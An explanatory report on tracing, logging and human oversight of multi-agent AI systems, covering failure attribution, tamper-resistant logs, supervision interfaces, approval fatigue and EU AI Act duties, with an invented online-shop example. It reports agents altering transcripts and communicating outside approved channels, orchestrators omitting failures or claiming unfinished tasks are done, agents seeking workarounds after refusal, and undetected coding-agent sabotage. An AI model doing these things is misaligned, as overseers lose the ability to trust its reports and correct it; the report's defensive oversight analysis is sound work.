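One successful rerun after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, because a model may act differently on the same input. In the meal and travel simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, 46% of failed runs succeeded when rerun unchanged. At that rate, a useless correction would be followed by three successes in three reruns about 10% of the time (0.46³ ≈ 0.10). A developer should therefore compare several corrected reruns with several unchanged ones.

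Other recent work trains small models for the task instead of using a general language model. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts each step into numbers and trains a model to find the unusual one. It was more accurate on Who&When than the methods it was compared with, and on the shorter logs it took 0.61 seconds per trace, while the fastest language model method took 2.92. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) judges each step together with the steps around it and the usual behaviour of the agent that took it. It identified the agent in 81.0% of cases and the step in 63.3%, compared with 54.3% and 32.7% for the general model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

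| Study | Material | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj, trained model | 81.0% | 63.3% |

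The last row is not directly comparable with the others. TracerTraj uses automatically generated labels, and a model trained on similar examples may learn patterns that don't occur elsewhere. Agent accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong step by that agent.

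Several new methods use the graph structure again. *DCFA* (2026) follows chains of dependencies, because existing methods become less accurate on long traces. *CoLFA* (2026) uses the handoffs between agents to group related steps that are interleaved with other agents' work in a chronological log. In the shop, this would place the pricing agent's entry next to the two actions that relied on it.

### When experts disagree

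All of these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by having three experts independently examine every step in 289 logs. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and had to explain what the agent should have done. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

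Experts can disagree about what counts as a mistake even when they fully understand the log. For example, if an agent starts with code, an analyst who expects it to search the web first would call that a mistake, while an analyst who accepts either approach would not. In the shop, all three experts would probably mark event 2, but some might also mark event 3 because the sales agent accepted $15 for a $40 lamp without asking.

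In and colleagues therefore ask models to rank suspicious steps, compare each ranking with one based on how many experts marked each step, and score the match from 0 to 1. On logs from a carefully designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random rankings scored 0.13. Combining Claude's answers with those of two OpenAI models raised the score to 0.50.

They conclude that earlier benchmarks, not the models, caused the poor results. This is only partly convincing, because their scoring gives credit for any step that one expert marked. That is easier than finding a single decisive error, a task on which Chen and colleagues reached only 30% even with full traces. But a short ranked list may be what a developer needs, because several steps are often worth repairing.

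### Records beyond the agents' reach

Attribution is useful only if the trace is accurate. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. An agent that can change its own record could also remove evidence of a mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in a summer 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents that were meant to be isolated communicated outside approved channels and altered some transcripts.

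The surrounding software should therefore write the log, and the storage should accept new entries but no changes to old ones. NIST's cybersecurity centre also calls for logs that the agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

A hash chain makes changes to a log easier to detect. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes entry 3, the fingerprint in entry 4 will no longer match. But anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite entry 3 and recalculate every later fingerprint. To detect this, someone outside the system has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint for comparison.

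Even an intact chain doesn't reveal an event that nobody recorded, and neither do the signed reports that agents can pass along a delegation chain. Zhao therefore separates integrity (nobody changed the entries) from completeness (no entries are missing). To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record that the agents don't write. In the shop, this could be the payment provider's list of transactions. A payment missing from the agents' log points to an omission, and a logged payment that the provider never received points to a false or failed entry.

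Zhao illustrates this with an invented company that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window. The mail server's log shows that the email went out, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the company's claim. For another email, the permission records for that hour have been lost, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved it. Having three separate records lets the auditor distinguish these cases, which also matters for legal record-keeping.

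### Volume, privacy and stated reasoning

Full traces can be very large. Suppose an agent makes 30 model calls, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to its context. If the software saves the entire input every time, it stores

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens

Only 60,000 of these tokens are new, so the software can save each piece of text once and record which pieces the agent had in its context at each call. If it replaces part of the context with a summary, it must save the summary too, or nobody can reconstruct what the agent read.

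Reading traces is often a bigger problem than storing them. METR received more than a thousand very long transcripts for its investigation and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable". A developer who uses agents to read traces should check a sample of the agents' findings against the original records.

A complete trace may also contain customers' messages, addresses and payment details, which makes it a target for attackers. Paduraru and colleagues would reduce this risk by storing only identifiers, fingerprints and partly blacked-out details. But leaving out the agents' inputs makes failures harder to explain, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it reduced step accuracy from 30% to 19%. Encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can open them and deleting them after a set period would keep the evidence available until then without exposing it to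 everyone who uses the log.

Recording an agent's reasoning does not solve the problem either, because that reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. The pricing agent might explain that it chose $15 to attract more buyers when it had in fact misread the discount. Chen and colleagues argue that recording what an agent received matters more than recording its reasoning. If the pricing agent repeatedly enters $15 when told "25% off" but $30 when told "reduce the price to $30", the wording probably caused the error, whatever explanation the agent gave.

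## How users supervise a group of agents

A trace helps a developer explain a failure after the run, but the seller needs to notice a mistake and step in while the agents are still working. With one agent, the seller gives an instruction and reads the answer before giving the next one. Schömbs and colleagues argue that with a group, the user becomes a "composer" who sets goals and limits and leaves the individual tasks to an orchestrator.

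They derive six design challenges from this change. An interface has to show what happens behind the orchestrator, let the user reach agents that work in parallel, and keep up with a group that creates new agents and spreads failures. It also has to involve the user in serious conflicts between agents, and help the user understand what each agent does and judge how far to trust it. Their conceptual paper draws on the developer tools of 2025 and on invented cases such as the online shop, and contains no tests with users.

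### Approving a plan and setting limits

Oversight can start before any agent acts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, in which the orchestrator turns a request into a list of steps and names the agent that will do each one. The user can edit the steps or ask for a new plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts. If the plan stops working, the orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to accept it. Reviewing the plan first lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agents spend time acting on it.

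When agents work in parallel, the user may approve the orchestrator's plan but never see the other agents' plans. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how a teammate can start in read-only mode and write a plan before it changes anything. When the teammate sends the plan to the lead, the software approves it immediately, and neither the lead nor the user reviews it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

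The user can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum refund, a list of permitted tools or a maximum number of agents. By default, Claude Code allows 20 subagents at once and three layers of delegation, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of subagents in a session. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed Codex's defaults as six open agent threads and one layer of delegation.

A permission meant for one agent can spread to the others. In Claude Code, if a background subagent asks to run a command and the user approves it for the rest of the session, the permission covers the whole session, including the main agent. Agents can also do more than the task called for while staying within their permissions, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out.

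### Progress and requests for help

While agents are running, the user usually sees a status line for each one. Claude Code's agent view, which Anthropic released as a research preview in May 2026, shows many sessions on one screen, each a separate conversation with an agent. Sessions that need an answer from the user appear above those that are working or finished. A small language model writes a one-line summary for each row. The user can open a row to read the latest output, reply or stop the session. The subagent panel in Cognition's Devin shows each subagent's status, elapsed time and number of tool calls.

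These screens can leave out part of the group. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, subagents and teammates that a session creates don't get their own rows, so the user has to open the session to find them. Users also can't tell from a "working" label whether the work is any good, and nobody can read everything the agents write. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce about 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Three such agents together write roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as one person can read.

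An agent that needs permission has to get the user's attention. Claude Code shows a background subagent's request in the main conversation and names the subagent. Codex labels the request with the thread it came from and lets the user open that thread before answering. According to Docker's *background agents*, its background agents can't ask for permission, so the software automatically refuses any action that would need approval. This avoids interrupting the user, but the agent may fail at its task or complete only part of it.

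Agents may need to consult a user for reasons other than permission. Claude Code's subagents do not have the tool for asking the user a question. A refunds agent built this way could ask for permission to pay $40, but if it was unsure whether a scratch counts as damage, it would have to guess or put the question in its report to the main agent.

The user may also lack the information to answer an approval prompt well. Suppose the sales agent asks to save a list of buyers' addresses to a shared folder, and the review agent later asks to send that folder to a marketing firm. Each request looks routine on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem for approval prompts, because the user may need information beyond the action itself. A better prompt for the second request would list the folder's contents and name the agent that put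 them there.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses a request. The user may therefore have to give a reason or a new instruction along with the refusal.

### Redirecting and pausing

A user who sees an agent going wrong can send it a correction. In Claude Code's agent teams, the user can write to any teammate directly. In Codex, the user can ask the orchestrator to steer a subagent. Going through the orchestrator keeps it informed, but the correction arrives later and in the orchestrator's words. A direct message is faster, but it can leave the orchestrator working from the old plan. For example, if the seller tells the pricing agent to stop giving discounts, the orchestrator may assign it another discount unless the software sends the orchestrator a copy of the message.

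Pausing gives the user time to think without ending the job. Magentic-UI shows the browser that its web agent controls, and the user can choose when to pause the agent, take over the browser, fix something and hand control back. In 2025, LangGraph Studio, a tool for building and testing groups of agents, let developers set "interrupts" in advance, which paused the agent before or after a chosen step, such as a tool call.

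Schömbs and colleagues doubt that either method would scale to many agents acting at once. Magentic-UI's orchestrator instructs one agent at a time, so pausing takes little coordination. When agents work in parallel, pausing the pricing agent doesn't pause the sales agent, which may keep selling at the price the seller wanted to check. The interface needs to let users pause the whole group as well as one agent, and agents must recheck prices and stock when they resume.

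### One stop command

Suppose the seller notices the mistaken $15 price for the lamp while the agents are still working. The orchestrator and the pricing agent are waiting for responses from their models. The sales agent is in the middle of a tool call, has a subagent writing product descriptions, and has started a script that updates 300 listings. The refunds agent has just sent a $25 payment. The seller presses stop at 10:05. In a well-designed system, the next 20 seconds might look like this.

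| Time | What happens | What is still active |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00 | The software blocks new tool calls and new subagents | Five agents, the script and the payment |
| 10:05:01 | It discards the answers that the orchestrator and pricing agent were waiting for, and ends their loops | Three agents, the script and the payment |
| 10:05:04 | The sales agent's tool call finishes, and the software ends that agent and its subagent | The refunds agent, the script and the payment |
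| 10:05:06 | The software ends the script, which has changed 120 listings | The refunds agent and the payment |
| 10:05:20 | The payment provider confirms the $25 refund, and the software ends the refunds agent | Nothing |

The software has to block new subagents first, because the orchestrator might otherwise mistake a stopped agent for a failed one and create a replacement. It also needs a record of which agent started which subagent and script, since the sales agent's helpers would otherwise keep running after it stops. The stop command can't recall the refund, because the payment provider received it before the seller pressed the button. The final screen should therefore list the 120 changed listings and the $25 payment, and show "stopped" only when nothing is still active.

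Current products fall short of this in several ways. When the user asks the lead of a Claude Code team to shut a teammate down, the lead sends a request that the teammate may refuse with an explanation. Teammates also finish their current request or tool call before shutting down, which can take time. The user can also select a teammate and stop it with a key. A background subagent's shell command can keep running after the subagent's turn ends, though the user can find and stop it in each session's list of such work. Leaving a session in agent view doesn't stop it, so a user who closes the window may wrongly assume that the agents have stopped.

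A stop command that depends on the orchestrator also fails when the orchestrator is the agent that has gone wrong. The surrounding software should carry out the command instead, just as it enforces permission limits.

### Reviewing and undoing

When the agents finish, the user usually receives a summary. Codex waits for all the requested results and returns one combined response. In an interactive Claude Code session with several layers of subagents, only the top-level subagent's summary comes back. A user who wants to know more has to open the transcripts or the trace, and with many agents it may not be obvious which one to open.

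Undoing an action is harder in a group because other agents may already have used its result. Changing the lamp's price back to $30 doesn't cancel the orders that buyers placed at $15. The seller has to follow the links in the trace from the wrong price to each listing, order and refund, and decide what to do about each one. The seller can't reverse some of these steps and can only make up for them, for example with an apology and a discount on the next order.

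Claude Code's command for rewinding a conversation rewinds the lead's session but does not restore teammates that run inside it. In the Magentic-UI study, four of the 12 participants asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, which would help users before they decide whether to allow it.

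### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect the user only if the user reads them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners in both the interviews and the survey said they gave up reviewing the information because of fatigue, time pressure or overload. Some clicked through familiar prompts. This is a problem for software that learns from past approvals, because it would treat quick approvals as evidence of trust when they may reflect habit or a deadline.

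*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. At least six reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

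A warning may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Two studies of people supervising several agents

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Most had recently used a research agent, but none had used this system. They found it fairly easy to use, scoring it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only 41.7% said they would like to use it frequently.

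Many participants wanted to leave tasks running in the background and return when a red dot showed that an agent needed them. Four found it easy to understand what had happened in the meantime, while two found it difficult. Checking ranged from reading all the code and screenshots to glancing at the result. One participant noticed that an agent had found five recipes out of six and thought that was good enough. Another saw that the ticket prices came from an unofficial website but trusted them anyway. The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can reveal problems but can't measure how common they are.

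Long and colleagues first interviewed 14 developers and researchers who often ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. The maximum each person had open at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who sent small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The participants often missed the most important moments, when an agent had hit an error or was waiting for an answer.

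The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which plans the division of work, keeps a log of each session and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small programming projects, one with the tool and one without, for up to 20 minutes per project. The order varied, so practice could not explain the difference between working with the tool and without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
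|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, and the last two are not. Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute and were much better at noticing which agent needed their attention, but they didn't feel much more able to change what that agent did. One of the two people who did not prefer the tool was "scared of giving up control" and felt less engaged with the details of the code.

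The speed gain probably overstates what a developer would see at work, because participants didn't have to review the code or merge the agents' changes, which take up much of a supervisor's time. All the participants came from the company that built the tool, and nearly all were fairly new to running agents in parallel. The tool both planned and monitored the work, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Each participant directed separate sessions, which is simpler than supervising subagents behind an orchestrator.

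### How many agents one person can supervise

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one operator can handle. A common estimate uses two quantities. N is the neglect time, meaning how long a robot can work well without attention, and I is the interaction time, meaning how long each check takes:

Fan-out = N / I + 1

If an agent runs for 12 minutes unattended and each check takes 3 minutes, one user can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. While one agent runs, the user has just enough time to check the other four.

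This estimate leaves out the time the user needs to remember what the next agent was doing. If switching takes S minutes, the estimate becomes N / (I + S) + 1. One minute of switching reduces the fan-out to 12/4 + 1 = 4, and three minutes reduce it to 12/6 + 1 = 3. Good logs and summaries are therefore worth having because they can shorten switching, even if they don't shorten the check itself.

The formula also assumes that no two agents need attention at the same time. If all five need it at once, the last one waits 12 minutes. If every run took exactly 12 minutes, the requests would then be spread out and the queue would disappear after one round. But real runs vary in length, so queues keep forming. The next table assumes that the user handles one agent at a time and that run and check times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 12 and 3 minutes. In the last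 row, switching time raises the average check time to 4 minutes.

| Agents | Switching time | Agents working, on average | Average wait for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 2.8 | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | None | 3.2 | 3.7 minutes |
| 6 | None | 3.5 | 5.4 minutes |
| 5 | 1 minute | 2.7 | 6.5 minutes |

If the agents took turns perfectly, four of the five would be working at any time. With random timing, an average of 3.2 are working, and a sixth agent raises that average by only about a third of an agent. If the user takes one minute to switch between agents, five agents get slightly less done than four would with no switching time.

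Waiting for the user does little harm if the agent has stopped, but the damage grows if the problem continues. If the shop sells one lamp a minute at a $15 loss, a 12-minute wait costs $180. Several agents are also likely to raise alarms at the same time, because a single cause, such as an outage at the marketplace, can block them all. The interface should rank alarms by how much damage a delay would do, and software should halt dangerous activity without waiting for the user.

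The estimate roughly matches practice. Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed worked with two to four sessions at once, and Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates. These figures don't confirm the formula, because nobody measured how long the agents ran or how long each check took. The default limits of 6 agents in Codex and 20 in Claude Code cap the load on the software and are a poor guide to how many agents a person can supervise.

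Companies face a similar limit, called the span of control, on how many employees one manager can supervise, and they deal with it by adding layers of management. A user who can handle five agents could direct 20 subagents through five orchestrators with four subagents each. But that user would be checking five summaries, and would know about the subagents' work only what the orchestrators included in them.

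### The orchestrator as the only contact

Dealing with a single orchestrator saves the user a lot of attention. Checking eight subagents for 3 minutes each would take 24 minutes, twice as long as each agent can run unattended, while reading one report from the orchestrator takes a few minutes. The orchestrator can also answer the subagents' simple questions and combine several difficult ones into a single interruption, which two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred.

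Some evidence suggests that an agent that rarely interrupts the user can still get useful help. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with a language model playing a user who knew something about each task. The system's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from the simulated user commenting on the system's plan and, in 18% of tasks, supplying the final answer when the agents had none. The simulated user also had a plan that a person had written for solving the task, which few real users would have.

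The drawback is that the orchestrator may omit a subagent's failure from its report. Schömbs and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but an illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. If each of eight subagents independently fails 5% of the time, at least one fails in 34% of runs (1 − 0.95⁸). If the orchestrator omits one in five failures, each subagent has a 1% chance of an unreported failure, and about 8% of runs contain at least one failure that the user isn't told about (1 − 0.99⁸).

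Anthropic warns that the lead agent of a Claude Code team, which acts as its orchestrator, may treat the work as finished before all the tasks are complete. Teammates also sometimes fail to mark a task as done. A status list can therefore overstate or understate the team's progress. A user who talks only to the orchestrator may also misplace their trust, because they are likely to judge the whole group by how well the orchestrator communicates.

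A sensible compromise is to keep the orchestrator as the user's usual contact but have the surrounding software report failed tool calls, missed deadlines and refused permissions directly to the user, without the orchestrator filtering them. Schömbs and colleagues suggest showing the group as an organisation chart and letting the user go down a level when needed. They also suggest that the user define in advance which conflicts between agents the orchestrator may settle. In the shop, the orchestrator might decide between a 5% and a 10% discount on its own but ask the seller before selling anything below cost.

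Consent also has to come from the user. In Claude Code, a teammate can't approve another agent's permission request for the user, and when a classifier screens actions, it treats a message claiming the user's approval as untrusted. Without these rules, the one agent in contact with the user could turn its guess about what the user wants into permission for the whole group.

### Every action, risky actions or a sample

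Suppose the shop's agents take 200 actions a day, 20 of which are hard to undo, such as large refunds and emails to suppliers. Checking one action takes the seller a minute. The seller can approve every action, approve only the 20 that are hard to undo, or let the agents act and inspect a random 10% afterwards.

| Method | Time per day | Can it prevent harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 200 minutes | Yes, if the seller keeps reading | Fatigue |
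| Approve risky actions | 20 minutes | Yes, for actions the software rates as risky | A wrong rating |
| Review a 10% sample | About 20 minutes | No, only repetition of a mistake | Rare mistakes |

Approving every action suits a short job or the first day with a new agent, when the seller is still learning what it does. But after an hour of harmless requests, the seller is likely to approve a harmful one too.

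Approval by risk is meant to save the seller's attention for the requests that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those known to be safe, and sends the rest to a person. The software rates actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Magentic-UI similarly allows scrolling without approval, always asks before uploading a file, and has a language model judge uncertain cases such as clicking a button.

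People disagree about when an agent should ask for approval. Six of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study thought that adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need approval, while two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary. Four wanted approval for payments or other high-risk actions. A product should therefore let users adjust which actions need approval, within limits that protect other people.

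A sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage, removes many approval prompts without a risk rating for each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) reports Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This only works for actions that stay inside the sandbox, which a refund does not. Claude Code also has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews commands and certain file changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no product that adapted its prompts to the risk of each action, but that no longer seems right given auto mode.

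A risk filter for several agents also has to assess combinations of actions. If it rates each action separately, it may allow one agent to save buyers' addresses in a folder and another to send that folder out, exposing the addresses. To catch this, the filter needs a record of where the data came from and which actions the other agents have already taken.

Sampling can't stop the first harmful action, but it can reveal a repeated mistake. If the software selects each action with a probability of 10%, it has a 10% chance of catching a mistake that occurs once. If the same mistake occurs 20 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Sampling also lets the seller estimate how often the agents go wrong, including in actions that don't trigger an approval prompt. The sample should include work from every agent, since a random one may miss an agent that acts rarely. None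 of the user studies described here tested sampling, so only this calculation supports its advantage over the other methods.

The seller would probably do best to approve the shop's 20 risky actions beforehand and check a sample of the other 180. That takes about 38 minutes a day instead of 200. If the sample includes a harmful action that the software had rated as safe, the seller can start requiring approval for that kind of action.

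## What the law requires when agents delegate to agents

The online seller can decide how closely to supervise the shop's agents, because the EU's AI Act does not prescribe a method for an ordinary shop. But the Act classifies AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and medicine as high-risk, and requires them to allow human oversight (Article 14) and keep automatic logs (Article 12). Neither article mentions agents that delegate to other agents, so companies have to work out for themselves how the duties apply.

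### Which systems, and from when

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definition of an AI system covers them, but describes the Commission's views on agents as "only preliminary". Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how many agents it has. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) does not count ordinary customer service agents as high-risk, even if they pay refunds. The shop's system is therefore not high-risk, whether it uses one agent or five.

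It must still comply with data protection law when handling the buyers' names and orders. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide such agents have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, no notice is needed when an agent communicates only with another machine, such as a buyer's agent.

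If the shop started offering payment in instalments and had its agents judge which buyers were creditworthy, that system would be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

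### Providers and deployers

The Act divides the duties mainly between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it for professional purposes. A provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it and so that it records events. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, suspend its use and inform the authorities.

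A deployer can become a provider without writing any software. Suppose the seller bought a general customer service product and began using it for credit checks. This changes the product's purpose, so under the European Commission's *Article 25* the seller takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, a small seller could have little of the information it needs to fulfil its new duties.

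The number of systems can also be unclear. Nannini and colleagues point out that an orchestrator with three specialist agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are also sold separately or work only as internal parts. If they count as four high-risk systems, each needs its own conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the requirements.

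### Five abilities and one refused buyer

Suppose the credit check works as a chain. A records agent collects a buyer's past payments, a scoring agent rates the risk, and the orchestrator decides and has the sales agent write to the buyer. The records agent confuses two buyers with the same name and attributes three missed payments to the wrong one, but the seller sees only "Declined: high risk".

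The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The overseer must understand what the system can and can't do, and be able to notice when it malfunctions. This requires knowing about the other agents as well as the orchestrator. The seller, for example, needs to know that the records agent matches buyers by name. The provider can't find every such weakness by testing, because an agent that chooses among k tools at each of n steps can take up to kⁿ paths, which is a million for ten tools and six steps.

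The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A chain of agents can make this bias worse, because a decision that passed through four agents may look as if it had been checked three times when each later agent just accepted the wrong payment history.

The seller has to know what "high risk" means to interpret the output correctly. It could mean that the buyer has missed payments, or only that the shop has no history for them. The answer is in the scoring agent's report to the orchestrator, so the seller must be able to open that report and the records behind it.

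The seller can easily override the decision if it is still waiting for approval. If the sales agent has already written to the buyer, the seller has to send a correction. The wrong score may also remain in the shop's records and count against the buyer next time, so the seller has to correct it there too.

Finally, the overseer must be able to halt the system "in a safe state". The stop command must reach every subagent and must not leave the buyer approved in one record and refused in another.

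Article 14 does not require a person to read every message between agents. As Nannini and colleagues interpret it, the provider's risk assessment determines whether someone must step in before an action. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards is not enough. A chain could therefore comply even if nobody routinely reads its intermediate outputs, provided the overseer can inspect them and intervene before serious harm occurs. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act specifies that two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

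### Oversight from outside the model

Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "never act without approval" is not sufficient oversight, because language models learn from texts that contain many examples of people and organisations evading oversight. Reinforcement learning may then reward a model for evading it if that improves its score. The limits must therefore be enforced outside the model. In the credit check, the software could withhold the tool for sending refusals until the seller releases each one.

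Besides blocking an action, they want the software to send the decision to a person with the authority to make it, and to record that person's reasons. To keep approval from becoming a bottleneck, the software should pause only the work that depends on the decision. For example, while the seller considers the refusal, the software holds the letter to the buyer, but another agent can keep checking the stock.

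Nannini and colleagues do not claim to know how to make oversight work for a long chain of agents. There is no validated method for determining whether oversight remains proportionate to the risk as agents delegate to one another, and there are no tested measures of how well people oversee several agents. The user studies of Magentic-UI and ParallelPilot do not fill this gap, since they involved everyday errands and small programming projects. Nannini and colleagues also leave open whether Article 14 allows oversight through later audits or whether legislators would have to amend it.

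Without tested methods, companies may appoint an overseer with little real control. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that such a person can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A seller who sees only "Declined: high risk" would be in that position.

The paper is a legal analysis, not a ruling. It also concludes that providers cannot currently sell high-risk agents in the EU if they can't trace how the agents' behaviour changes over time. The rules have since been postponed until December 2027, so this is only a prediction of how authorities will apply them.

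### What the logs must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must let the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

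Article 12 lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require other systems to log which agent assigned a task to which. But a log of only the orchestrator's decision would not show that the records agent had confused two buyers, so it would be of little use for identifying risks. In practice, a provider will probably need to record the handoffs and the data each agent used.

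Nannini and colleagues write that toolkits such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen do not produce records that satisfy Article 12. They present no test of this, and a developer can add missing fields. They also warn against relying on an agent's own account of its work, because researchers have observed agents reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. The provider must also avoid logging more personal data than necessary.

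Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. If another company runs the scoring agent on its own servers, the seller may not have that agent's logs. The seller's contract with that company should therefore guarantee access to them.

### Standards that are still drafts

European standards are meant to turn these general duties into technical requirements. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

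Nannini and colleagues found that the planned European standards did not cover agents that delegate to other agents. That finding may no longer hold, because it was based on the plans of January 2026, before human oversight had its own draft. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The version in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, is titled "Logging", and human oversight now has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists its publication date as 7 August and the end of public comment as 7 October.

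The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. It offers only guidance, so following it will not create a legal presumption of compliance. According to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes a single system that presents separate results to a human reviewer, which does not describe an orchestrator with subagents.

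### Guidance from Spain, Singapore and the United States

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages on agents and personal data. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AEPD confirms that an organisation that deploys agents and decides what the personal data is for remains responsible for what the agents do with it. The AEPD also adopts a "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous actions that affect people.

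As with spending limits, agents can each follow this rule and still break it together. In the shop, one agent might read buyers' messages and look up their addresses, and a second might send parcels based on the first agent's report. Neither agent does all three things, but a malicious message could still influence where a parcel goes. The rule has to apply to the whole chain of agents to be effective.

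Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, has published what Nannini and colleagues call the first national governance framework specifically for agentic AI. They summarise its principles as "bounding risks upfront, risk-by-design, and meaningful human accountability". NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that NIST identifies three problems: chains of decisions are longer and more opaque, there is "emergent behaviour from multi-agent coordination", and meaningful real-time oversight of long-running autonomous processes is impossible in practice.

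If NIST is right about the third problem, attempts to override or stop a system will often come too late in long jobs. Much of the protection would then have to come from limits set in advance, as in Singapore's first principle. The next table separates these frameworks from binding law.

| Rule or document | Force | Status in early December 2026 |
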